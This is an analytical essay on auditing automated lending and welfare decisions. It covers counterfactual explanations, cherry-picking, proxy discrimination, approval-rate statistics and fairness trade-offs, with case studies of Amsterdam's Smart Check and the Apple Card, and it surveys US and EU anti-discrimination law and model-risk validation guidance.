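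Barocas and colleagues warn that choosing the change that is easiest to make could also conceal that a decision depended mainly on something the applicant cannot change, such as race, and lead her to believe that the outcome was under her control.

Even a feature that an applicant can change may not change by itself. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that uses income and length of employment. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have been enough might move to a better-paid job, but this resets her length of employment, and the lender refuses her again. If she had waited for a raise, a smaller increase in income might have been enough, because her length of employment would have grown. The explanation was true, but it assumed that her income would rise while her length of employment stayed the same, which would not have happened in either case.

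Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats features as independent. They defend this partly because counterfactuals can help people find mistakes in their data, and a mistake in one field need not affect the others. This is a good defence when people use counterfactuals to contest a decision, but not when they use them to decide what to do next. They do suggest calculating combined changes, such as a new income together with a new career, to keep the altered case realistic.

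An applicant may also make only part of the recommended change, or go too far. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have been in their jobs for two to four years but not those who have stayed for five or more. An applicant advised to stay in her job longer could then lose the advantage by staying for five years. Loans also come at different interest rates. An applicant who learns how to qualify for a loan at a high rate may not learn how to get a low one, or even that a low one is available. The lender could choose to explain the outcome that earns it the most.

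The model may also change before Ana applies again. If she clears her debt but the lender has raised its threshold to 70, her 65 points will no longer be enough. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could keep using the old model for people who have received an explanation, or agree by contract to give them the result it described if they make the change within a set period. But lenders often retrain a model because conditions have changed, so such a promise might oblige them to make loans they now expect to lose money on. Without the promise, the explanation Ana received describes only a past decision. An auditor can check it by running the version of the model that refused her, but the check does not show what will happen when she reapplies.

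### Selective reporting

A lender that can choose among several true counterfactuals can conceal a factor in its decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who is refused a loan and told that she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change fewer features, so it should have reported the second counterfactual, which changes only one.

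Under their definition, the lender's models and explanation methods produce a set of possible explanations for each applicant. The lender has a criterion for ranking them and a fixed rule for breaking ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not the one ranked first. A lender that follows its own procedure therefore does not cherry-pick, even if the procedure is bad. For example, a lender that breaks ties alphabetically does not cherry-pick when it tells Ana about her debt and not her missed payment.

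A lender can also choose the criterion for selecting an explanation after seeing the candidates. Hinns and colleagues describe a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. The explanation with the fewest changes raises her income to €28,000 and changes her sex to male. Another makes her a year older, with an income of €26,000 and a permanent job, without changing her sex. If the lender instead measures the straight-line distance from her rescaled data, the second explanation is slightly closer, at 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first. Both criteria are defensible, and the explanation doesn't show which one the lender started with.

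A further experiment tested whether an outside auditor could detect selective reporting, using a public census dataset and DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals partly at random. The simulated provider secretly avoided explanations that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. When the auditor had the full code and the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, rerunning the code exposed the selective reporting. When the provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, its explanations for the first ten people were all consistent with that claim. The auditor would have found contradictions, in 8 cases, only after checking 100 people.

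Detection was harder when the auditor did not know the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices. The researchers made 100 paired comparisons between a search that could change any feature and one that could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of them, the restricted search changed fewer features on average, so by that measure a provider using it to hide the role of sensitive features looked better. This fits the judgement of Sovrano and colleagues, who gave DiCE the lowest mark for stability. An auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting selection. Even one who reproduces every explanation exactly cannot rule out that the provider tried other settings first without disclosing them.

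Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should agree on a procedure for each sector in advance, including how providers choose seeds, rather than rely on catching providers afterwards. That seems right for explanations. But an auditor who suspects a lender of hiding the role of sex does not have to prove that the lender selected its explanations. If the auditor can submit applications, it is much easier to change the applicant's sex and see whether the decision changes.

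### What a single-input test establishes

Removing Ana's missed payment proves that her refusal depended on it, but the same test can give a different result for another applicant. Ben has none of Ana's problems, and adding a missed payment lowers his score from 80 to 70, which is still enough for the loan. The eight possible applicants form four pairs that differ only in the missed payment. The missed payment changes the decision in the two pairs with high debt but not in the other two. An auditor who tested only people like Ben would wrongly conclude that a missed payment doesn't matter. The report of a test should state which applicants the auditor used and how many of the decisions changed. It should also give the change in score, because a difference that changes no decision now, such as the 5 points for a short credit history, could lead to refusals under a new threshold.

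An auditor can test a protected characteristic in the same way if it is one of the model's inputs. US employment law uses a similar idea. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 decision on sex discrimination, the Supreme Court said its test for causation was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

A counterfactual explanation can incidentally reveal the use of a protected characteristic. In the law school example, Wachter and colleagues printed results for five students. With their recommended distance, the explanations for both black students included changing their race to white, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The explanations for the three white students did not change race. Wachter and colleagues caution that this does not show race was irrelevant to those three predictions, because a counterfactual describes only some of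 the things a decision depends on. An auditor would find out by changing only race for all five students. Wachter and colleagues add that dependence on a protected characteristic does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, since the law may allow a justification.

### When the characteristic is not an input

Most lenders would not give a model the applicant's sex. Suppose the invented lender adds a rule that takes 25 points from anyone who works part-time, and that 60% of the women who apply work part-time but only 10% of the men. A woman who works part-time and has no other problems scores 55, and the lender refuses her. If the auditor changes the sex on her application form, or on any other applicant's, the score stays the same because the model doesn't receive that field. Yet the rule lowers women's scores by 15 points on average and men's by 2.5.

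Part-time work is a proxy for sex here, and the single-input test misses it. Changing the applicant from part-time to full-time would raise her score to 80, but this shows only that her refusal depends on part-time work. Changing one application can't show that the rule mainly disadvantages women. For that, the auditor needs a different kind of test, which compares outcomes between groups of applicants.

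An auditor can change the proxies for a protected characteristic along with the characteristic itself. For example, the auditor can ask what a woman's whole loan application would have looked like if she had been a man, and whether the lender would have approved it. This requires a causal model of how sex affects working hours, income and everything else on the form. The auditor also has to decide which of these effects the lender may legitimately take into account.

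In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) propose a counterfactual measure of discrimination. A lender publishes a graph of causes and effects in advance and marks each link as allowed or forbidden. The measure is the share of applicants whose decision would change if their gender were different but influenced the decision only through the forbidden links. They tested it on simulated credit applicants, with a direct effect of gender built into the data. The measure was 0.430 with the correct graph, but leaving out the direct link reduced it to 0.012, which hid the discrimination.

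Publishing the graph in advance prevents a lender from redrawing it after a complaint, but the original graph may still be wrong. Kareem and Çeliktaş also report a high value, 0.386, for a case they describe as discrimination by proxy, in which the data penalise people over 55. But they generated age independently of gender, so age cannot be a proxy for gender in their data, and the result is not evidence that the measure would detect a real proxy.

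### Whether race or sex can change alone

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to the idea of detecting discrimination by changing race and holding everything else fixed. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is not a separate trait that one could remove from a person while leaving the rest unchanged. This objection does not rest on the practical impossibility of changing someone's race. Kohler-Hausmann and many social scientists hold that racial categories come from history and social practice, including segregated schools and housing, and that they affect what the other facts about a person mean.

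For example, a researcher might give a black and a white applicant the same high school diploma to make them equally qualified. But because many American cities neglected schools in black neighbourhoods, an employer may read the same diploma differently for each applicant. The researcher could specify a mostly white school for both, but then the black applicant is unusual in a way that the white one is not. An integrated school is no more neutral if the city has hardly any. Kohler-Hausmann argues that no experiment can isolate "race alone", because no such thing exists. In her view, someone has to decide which applicants deserve equal treatment, and this requires knowledge of society and a moral view about fairness.

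Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, restate this as a problem about causal models, in which one must be able to change each variable independently of the others. If having a certain name or education is part of being a certain race, then race and names cannot both be variables in one model. They discuss several earlier replies. Greiner and Rubin proposed studying the effect of perceived race, which an experimenter can change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in the field, where researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with discrimination. Mossé and colleagues think the same problem arises for perceived race, since people's perception of race is bound up with their perception of names and schools. Sen and Wasow treated race as a bundle of components that one can change separately.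 Weinberger treated names and similar facts as signals of race, not parts of it.

Mossé and colleagues illustrate their own solution with a bird trained to peck at red things. Changing an object from red to blue always changes its exact shade too, perhaps from crimson to cyan, but it would be odd to conclude that redness does not cause the pecking. They put colours in one causal model and shades in another, and link the two with a rule for which shades count as red. Race can likewise be a cause in one model while the facts that constitute it appear in another, so changing race means changing some of those facts.

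This is harder to apply if different ways of changing race have different effects, as they may, whereas every shade of red has the same effect on the bird. For example, replacing "Harvard" with "Howard", a historically black university, could affect an employer differently from replacing "Greg" with "Jamal". Mossé and colleagues accept that deciding which changes to make, and how to combine their effects, is partly a moral question. They show that one can coherently call race a cause, but an auditor must still make much the same judgement as Kohler-Hausmann's objection requires.

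The *Bostock* case shows why this judgement matters. An employer dismissed a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman who was attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman who was attracted to women, whom the employer would also have dismissed. Both sides changed the man's sex but disagreed about what to hold fixed.

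The way a database records people's attributes can determine what a counterfactual test holds fixed, and therefore its result, without anyone noticing. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has a partner of the same sex. If its form records the applicant's sex and the partner's sex, changing a gay man's sex in the data produces a woman with a male partner, whom the lender approves. If the form instead records the applicant's sex and whether the couple is same-sex, the same change produces a woman in a same-sex couple, whom the lender still refuses. The lender's rule is the same in both cases, but only the first test shows that changing the applicant's sex changes the decision.

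The narrow test of a model is meaningful despite the objection, because an auditor can change the field marked "sex" and leave all the others alone. If the output changes, the model uses that field. The objection applies to the further inference that, because changing this field made no difference, sex made no difference to how the lender treated her.

### Paired applications

Researchers tested for discrimination in this way long before lenders used machine learning. They sent employers or landlords matched applications that differed in a sign of race or sex. Mossé and colleagues describe the best-known example, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names that sounded either black or white. Applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more invitations to interview, and a better résumé helped them more than it helped applicants with black-sounding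 names. Researchers have since adapted the method to language models.

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that résumé experiments can provide evidence of discrimination. She argues that they are convincing because most people believe applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response whatever their race, not because, as is usually argued, the researchers have isolated race from everything else. The two sides therefore disagree more about why the experiments show discrimination than about whether they do, so a court or regulator could act on a large difference in responses without first settling what race is.

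A finding of no difference is harder to interpret. Mossé and colleagues point out that matched applicants may be unrepresentative of their groups, and that few or no real people may fit one of the descriptions. An employer might treat black and white graduates of the same university alike and still reject most black applicants because of the schools they usually attend. An auditor who infers from equal treatment of the pairs that there is no discrimination has to assume that no other comparison matters.

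Paired applications to a lender test the whole procedure, including the staff. If the model does not receive applicants' names, changing a name cannot change its score, but a loan officer who sees the name might still treat the applicant differently. An auditor who tests only the model would miss this.

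## Testing for discrimination without knowing the mechanism

An auditor has to compare outcomes for men and women as groups to discover that the lender's rule against part-time workers mainly affects women. The comparison needs only a list of decisions and each applicant's sex, so it works even for a model that nobody can explain. What it proves depends on the kind of discrimination the law forbids.

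### Three claims about discrimination

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex. Disparate impact means disproportionate harm from a rule that does not mention the characteristic. Some laws forbid disparate impact unless the organisation can justify the rule. A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about the characteristic, and using one can amount to either kind of discrimination.

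In the earlier example, 60% of female applicants work part-time, compared with 10% of male applicants. If equal numbers of men and women apply, 86% of part-time applicants are women. A lender that penalises part-time work discriminates directly if it does so to keep women out, but not if it does so because part-time workers default more often. In the second case, the rule may still have an unlawful disparate impact. The formula and the decisions would be the same in both cases, so the auditor needs design documents, emails or testimony to establish the lender's reason.

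| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Direct discrimination | The model's inputs and code, single-input tests, and records of why staff chose a rule |
| Disparate impact | Outcomes by group, then evidence about the business need and the alternatives |
| Proxy use | The link between the feature and the group, and the feature's effect on decisions; also the lender's purpose, if the claim is intentional discrimination |

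Several features can together act as a proxy for sex even if none does alone. An auditor can check for this by training a second model to predict sex from the lender's features. If it succeeds, the features contain information about sex, but the auditor still has to show that the lender's model uses it.

### Comparing approval rates

Suppose the lender approved 600 of 1,000 men and 225 of 500 women last year. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, so the gap is 15 points and the women's rate is 0.75 times the men's. Some of the gap could be due to chance. The usual 95% interval for the difference between two rates is

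(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

where *p* is a group's approval rate and *n* is its number of applicants. The square root comes to 0.027, so the interval runs from about 10 to 20 points, and chance is a poor explanation. With a tenth of the applicants and the same rates, it would run from about −2 to 32 points. This includes zero, so the auditor could not rule out chance. (Nobody can approve 22.5 women, but the interval includes zero with either 22 or 23.)

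A small lender can therefore have a large disparity that no auditor can confirm. At a very large lender, an audit can confirm a disparity that few people would think important. If the lender approved 60% of 200,000 men and 59.5% of 200,000 women, the interval for the difference would run from 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, which excludes zero.

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for deciding when a gap in employment selection rates is large enough to matter. Under this four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of adverse impact. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. But the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.67 to 0.84, so the auditor can be confident that a gap exists but not that the lender's process fails the rule.

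The four-fifths rule also gives different results for approvals and refusals. If a lender approves 98% of men and 92% of women, the ratio is 0.94 and the lender passes easily. But it refuses 2% of men and 8% of women, so women are four times as likely to be refused. An auditor should report the rates and the number of applicants, because the ratio alone shows neither.

### Error rates and calibration

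The lender might reply that fewer of the women who applied would have repaid, and that a fair model should be equally accurate for both sexes instead of approving them equally often. But a model can be equally accurate in one sense and not in another. Suppose someone could know how every applicant would have behaved:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Approved, and how many of them repay | 600, of whom 480 | 225, of whom 180 |
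| Refused, and how many of them would have repaid | 400, of whom 160 | 275, of whom 110 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 80% |
| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 40% | 40% |
| Share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses | 25% | 38% |
| Share of bad borrowers whom the lender approves | 33% | 21% |

In both groups, 80% of approved applicants repay, and refused men and women would have repaid at the same rate as each other, so a decision means the same thing for men and women. This property is called calibration, and for a model with many scores it requires that men and women with the same score repay equally often. Yet a woman who would have repaid is much more likely to be refused than a man who would have.

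The cause is the difference in base rates, the shares of each group who would repay, which are 64% for men and 58% for women. Let *b* be the base rate, *v* the share of approved applicants who repay, *t* the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves, and *f* the share of bad borrowers whom it approves. For any group,

f = t × b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v

For men, this gives 0.75 × 1.78 × 0.25 = 0.33. If *v* and *t* are the same for both groups but *b* is not, *f* has to differ. The main exception is a lender so accurate that nobody it approves defaults, which makes *f* zero for everyone. Equal approval rates do not remove the disparity either, because if *v* is also the same, *t* must be lower in the group with more good borrowers.

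An auditor who reports that a model is "fair" has chosen one criterion of fairness, and someone else could apply a different criterion to the same decisions and find the model unfair. The auditor cannot use statistics to determine which criterion the law requires.

Lenders also never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. An auditor can calculate *v* from the lender's records but not *t* or *f*, unless the lender approved some applicants regardless of their scores or the auditor can estimate the missing outcomes from another source.

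### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for checking welfare applications, called Smart Check, shows how these criteria conflict in practice. The model was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

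The newsroom Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a readable model with 15 features, which did not include gender or nationality. It flagged every application with a risk score above 0.56. Lighthouse obtained the code, and the city ran Lighthouse's tests on the applicants' data and returned totals for each group. For the original model, the results by nationality were:

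| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the second measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and by the third, 70% more likely. By the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch ones were counted as worth investigating. These base rates depend on caseworkers' judgements, which the city admitted were subjective.

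The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The Pulitzer Center reports that men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they tended to err in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

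To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among cases that did not deserve investigation, it did the reverse. In a new test, this almost eliminated the gap between the two groups on the city's chosen measure. But the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants in how often the model flagged people who did not need investigation.

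When base rates differ, the measures cannot all be equal across groups, but a model with better information about the applicants, which reweighting did not add, could still reduce several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the case in calling such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on all incoming applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem than those started by caseworkers. The city abandoned the project that November. A threshold that was too low probably explains the extra investigations, since more than half of the training cases deserved investigation but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The threshold does not explain why the bias reversed,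 and Lighthouse did not find the cause.

The city did not foresee this result, even though its model was readable. Anyone could see how each feature affected the score, but the disparities also depended on who applied and which applicants had made mistakes. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Dutch Algorithm Register, still states that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, but that finding comes from the test before the pilot.

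Lighthouse's audit was also limited because Lighthouse had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own results. The council of welfare recipients and advocates that advised the city objected that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. None of these measures could resolve that objection.

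### When a disparity is lawful

A disparate impact case usually starts with a disparity. Under the official commentary on Regulation B that applied until July 2026, a practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend that effect. The lender had a defence if the practice served a legitimate business need and no less disparate method could reasonably serve that need "as well".

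The lender with the 15-point gap would therefore have to show what its model achieves. If the gap came from the part-time rule, the lender could support the rule with records showing that part-time workers default more often than full-time workers with similar debts, but not with a SHAP value showing that part-time work lowers scores. Even a justified rule could be unlawful if another rule would serve the lender as well and produce a smaller gap.

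Auditors often try to separate justified from unjustified differences by comparing people with similar finances. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service could not explain why. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the decisions, and published the outcome in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

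The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 until the first complaints. It used regression, which estimates how strongly a characteristic such as sex is associated with an outcome among people alike in other recorded respects. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. It also read several thousand pages of records and found no policy of judging women by a different standard.

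The department asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decision about each person who had complained. In every case the bank could identify the factors, such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances typically had different credit scores, and in some couples only one spouse was named on the mortgage. The department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, but concluded that it had not broken fair lending law.

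This is good evidence that the bank did not treat women worse than men with the same credit records. It is weaker evidence about disparate impact, because controlling for a factor assumes that the lender is allowed to use it. Suppose nobody has high debt, a missed payment or a short credit history, and the invented lender refuses all part-time workers and approves everyone else, which comes to 90% of men and 40% of women. A regression that controls for part-time work would find no effect of sex, even though the part-time rule causes the whole gap, because men and women with the same work status get the same decision.

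The department acknowledges that income, credit history and similar variables often reflect past discrimination, although lenders may lawfully consider them. It did not publish approval rates by sex or the results of its regression, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap was before it controlled for these variables.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Machine learning makes it easier to look for an alternative, because many models can predict about equally well. Caraker and colleagues found that changing only the random seed often changed which features mattered most. Equally accurate models may also refuse different people, so their effects on men and women may differ.

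A lender can search for a less discriminatory alternative without anyone having to understand how the models work. It trains hundreds of models, varying the features, the settings, the random seed and the weight given to each past case. It can also penalise disparity during training. It then measures every model's accuracy and disparity on cases held back from training, discards the models that predict too poorly, and looks for a smaller disparity among the rest.

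Suppose the search finds a model that approves 580 of the 1,000 men and 250 of the 500 women. The ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's rises from 0.75 to 0.86. Of the 830 people approved, 168 default, compared with 165 of 825 under the existing model. Whether the new model meets the lender's needs "as well" depends on whether three more defaults and five more loans matter, which can't be determined from these statistics. The difference in defaults is also small enough to be due to chance.

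The smallest gap found in a large search is probably partly due to luck. With 1,000 men and 500 women in the test data, a measured gap has a standard error of 2.7 points. If 200 models all had a true gap of 15 points and independent errors, the smallest measured gap would be about 7.5 points. Models tested on the same people have similar errors in their measured gaps, so luck has a smaller effect in practice, but the lender should still confirm its choice on new applicants. Even a clear improvement in testing may not last in use, as happened with Amsterdam's corrected model.

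A single model is enough to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, if its results hold on new data. An unsuccessful search shows only that the lender did not find one among the models it tried. A lender could make failure likely by varying only the random seed, so an auditor should check what the search covered and how much accuracy the lender was willing to give up.

Critics see a legal danger in the search, because the lender chooses a model partly for its effects on protected groups. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that ended the old test, argues that liability for disparate impact pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race or sex, which may itself be unconstitutional. Opponents replied that the agency had given no examples of lenders doing this, and that lenders do not have a fixed number of loans to share out. The objection seems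 strongest against a lender that aims for equal numbers. A lender that considers sex when choosing between equally accurate models, but applies the chosen model identically to everyone, does not treat any applicant differently because of sex, though courts may not accept that distinction.

### American credit law after April 2026

The CFPB published its rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. The new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that function as proxies if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on protected characteristics.

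The CFPB's main argument is about the wording of the credit statute, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" sex, race and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact under employment and housing laws partly because they contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect", and the credit statute has no such phrase. Opponents answer that the Court also recognised disparate impact under a section of the Fair Housing Act that covers property loans and lacks such a phrase. The CFPB replies that this section is closely connected to others that do indicate liability for effects.

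A 1976 Senate report supports the opponents, since it says courts may look at the effects of a lender's practices. Lower courts have mostly accepted or assumed that the statute covers disparate impact, but have done little analysis of its text. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and courts do not have to follow the agency's reading.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the organisations representing them.

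For now, an auditor cannot treat an unjustified 15-point gap as a breach of Regulation B. The gap may still help prove intentional discrimination, but the CFPB left the courts to decide whether statistics alone could be enough. It also declined to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' demographics to test themselves.

*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the rule, explains that people can still bring disparate impact claims about mortgages under the Fair Housing Act. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims, but the right to bring them comes from the statute. For credit cards and car loans, whether people can bring these claims depends on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with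 strong laws.

States can also set different standards of evidence. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the complaint alleges that a claimant may rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is large or statistically significant. It also alleges that lenders must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. If that is right, a lender in New Jersey would need to document its search for alternatives thoroughly.

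Comparing a lender's borrowers with the census can reveal that the lender discouraged people from applying, but the census also includes people who did not want a loan.

### Indirect discrimination in the EU

Indirect discrimination under EU law does not require intent. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A lender can hardly call a rule necessary if a less harmful one would work as well. EU equality directives cover sex and ethnic origin in services such as credit, and in employment they also cover age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. They set no numerical limit like the four-fifths rule.

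A European auditor may have more trouble getting the data. Comparing outcomes by ethnic origin requires knowing or estimating each applicant's origin, and the GDPR gives such data special protection. The AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI extended this permission to deployers and other AI systems, subject to safeguards. A bank that bought its credit model from a vendor therefore has a clearer legal basis for testing the model on its own applicants.

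### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while publishing a ratio of 0.5.

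The city's rules let an audit combine data from several employers, which can reverse the result. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 50 of 100 (50%) | 152 of 400 (38%) | 0.76 |
| Employer Y | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Combined | 130 of 500 (26%) | 167 of 500 (33%) | 1.28 |

Women do worse at both employers but appear to do better overall, because most of them applied to the employer that selects more people. A candidate reading the combined figures would get the wrong impression of both employers.

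The law also depends on employers to admit that they use such a tool. The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The published ratios therefore come from employers that chose to comply and provide little information about the rest.

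## Validating a complex model, or requiring an interpretable one

A lender that treats men and women alike may still use a model that predicts badly. The invented lender deducts 15 extra points from applicants with both high debt and a missed payment, and comparing approval rates cannot show whether these applicants default often enough to justify the deduction. Bank supervisors advise banks to settle such questions by validation, testing whether a model is soundly built and performs as intended. Some researchers think validating a black box is a poor substitute for using a model that people can understand.

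### The parts of validation

The main American text is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other bank regulators on 17 April 2026. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative AI. The guidance divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring, and adds advice on models from vendors.

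To assess conceptual soundness, a validator examines the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran. For the lender's formula, a validator would ask why the developers added the 15-point penalty, how many past borrowers had both problems, and whether those borrowers resemble today's applicants. These questions are harder to answer for a model made of 500 trees, because nobody chose its terms for a reason. The agencies accept that evaluating a model's theory is not always practical, and suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives. A bank can therefore follow the guidance without anyone understanding how its model computes a score.

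Both alternatives have weaknesses. The agencies do not specify which interpretability measures they mean, and a validator who relies on SHAP values must account for their dependence on the baseline. Benchmarking compares a model's outputs with another model's, but two models trained on the same records can make the same mistake. The pneumonia researchers believed that their neural network had learned the same pattern about asthma as their rule-based model. If they were right, comparing the two models would have shown agreement.

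Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on another. Suppose it predicts default rates of 5%, 10% and 20% for three groups of borrowers, and the actual rates are 10%, 20% and 40%. The model ranks the groups in the correct order, but a lender that used its predictions to set interest rates would charge too little.

To check whether predicted default rates are too high or too low, a validator could take 1,000 borrowers with a predicted rate of 10%. If they default independently, the number of defaults should fall between about 81 and 119 in 95% of such groups, so 130 defaults would warrant an investigation. But a recession makes many people default at once, which widens the range of defaults consistent with a sound model. The validator has to find out whether the model is wrong or the economy has worsened.

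The lender can never test its 15-point penalty on its new loans, because the penalty applies only to people it refuses. It could instead use records from before it adopted the rule, or another lender's data.

Ongoing monitoring repeats such checks as products, customers and markets change. A bank using a vendor's model may have to do this without access to the code, the training data or the method. The agencies still advise the bank to learn about the model's design and development data, and to check its predictions against outcomes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 UK survey in which half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because these came from third parties.

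A model that discriminates unlawfully could pass all these checks if it predicts defaults accurately. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so validation in their sense mainly protects the bank. A favourable validation report gives an auditor evidence about the model's performance, but the auditor still has to examine how the lender treats applicants.

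### Guidance that nobody enforces

The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe practices. An auditor can use the guidance as a criterion if the bank has adopted it as its own policy, but should not report a departure from it as a breach of regulation.

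The text it replaced, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), was more specific. (The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.)

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Who validates | Generally people who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in the result | Rigour matters more than organisational structure, though those who challenge a model need enough independence to be objective |
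| Serious faults | Bar or tightly restrict the model until the bank fixes them, and reject it if that is impossible | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment may be warranted |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates | "Adequate" |

The change in documentation probably matters most to an outside auditor, the kind of unfamiliar reader the 2011 guidance described. That guidance also recommended sensitivity analysis, in which a validator changes the inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps. It advised banks to study cases where staff overrode the model as well. If overrides consistently improved the results, the model probably needed revision.

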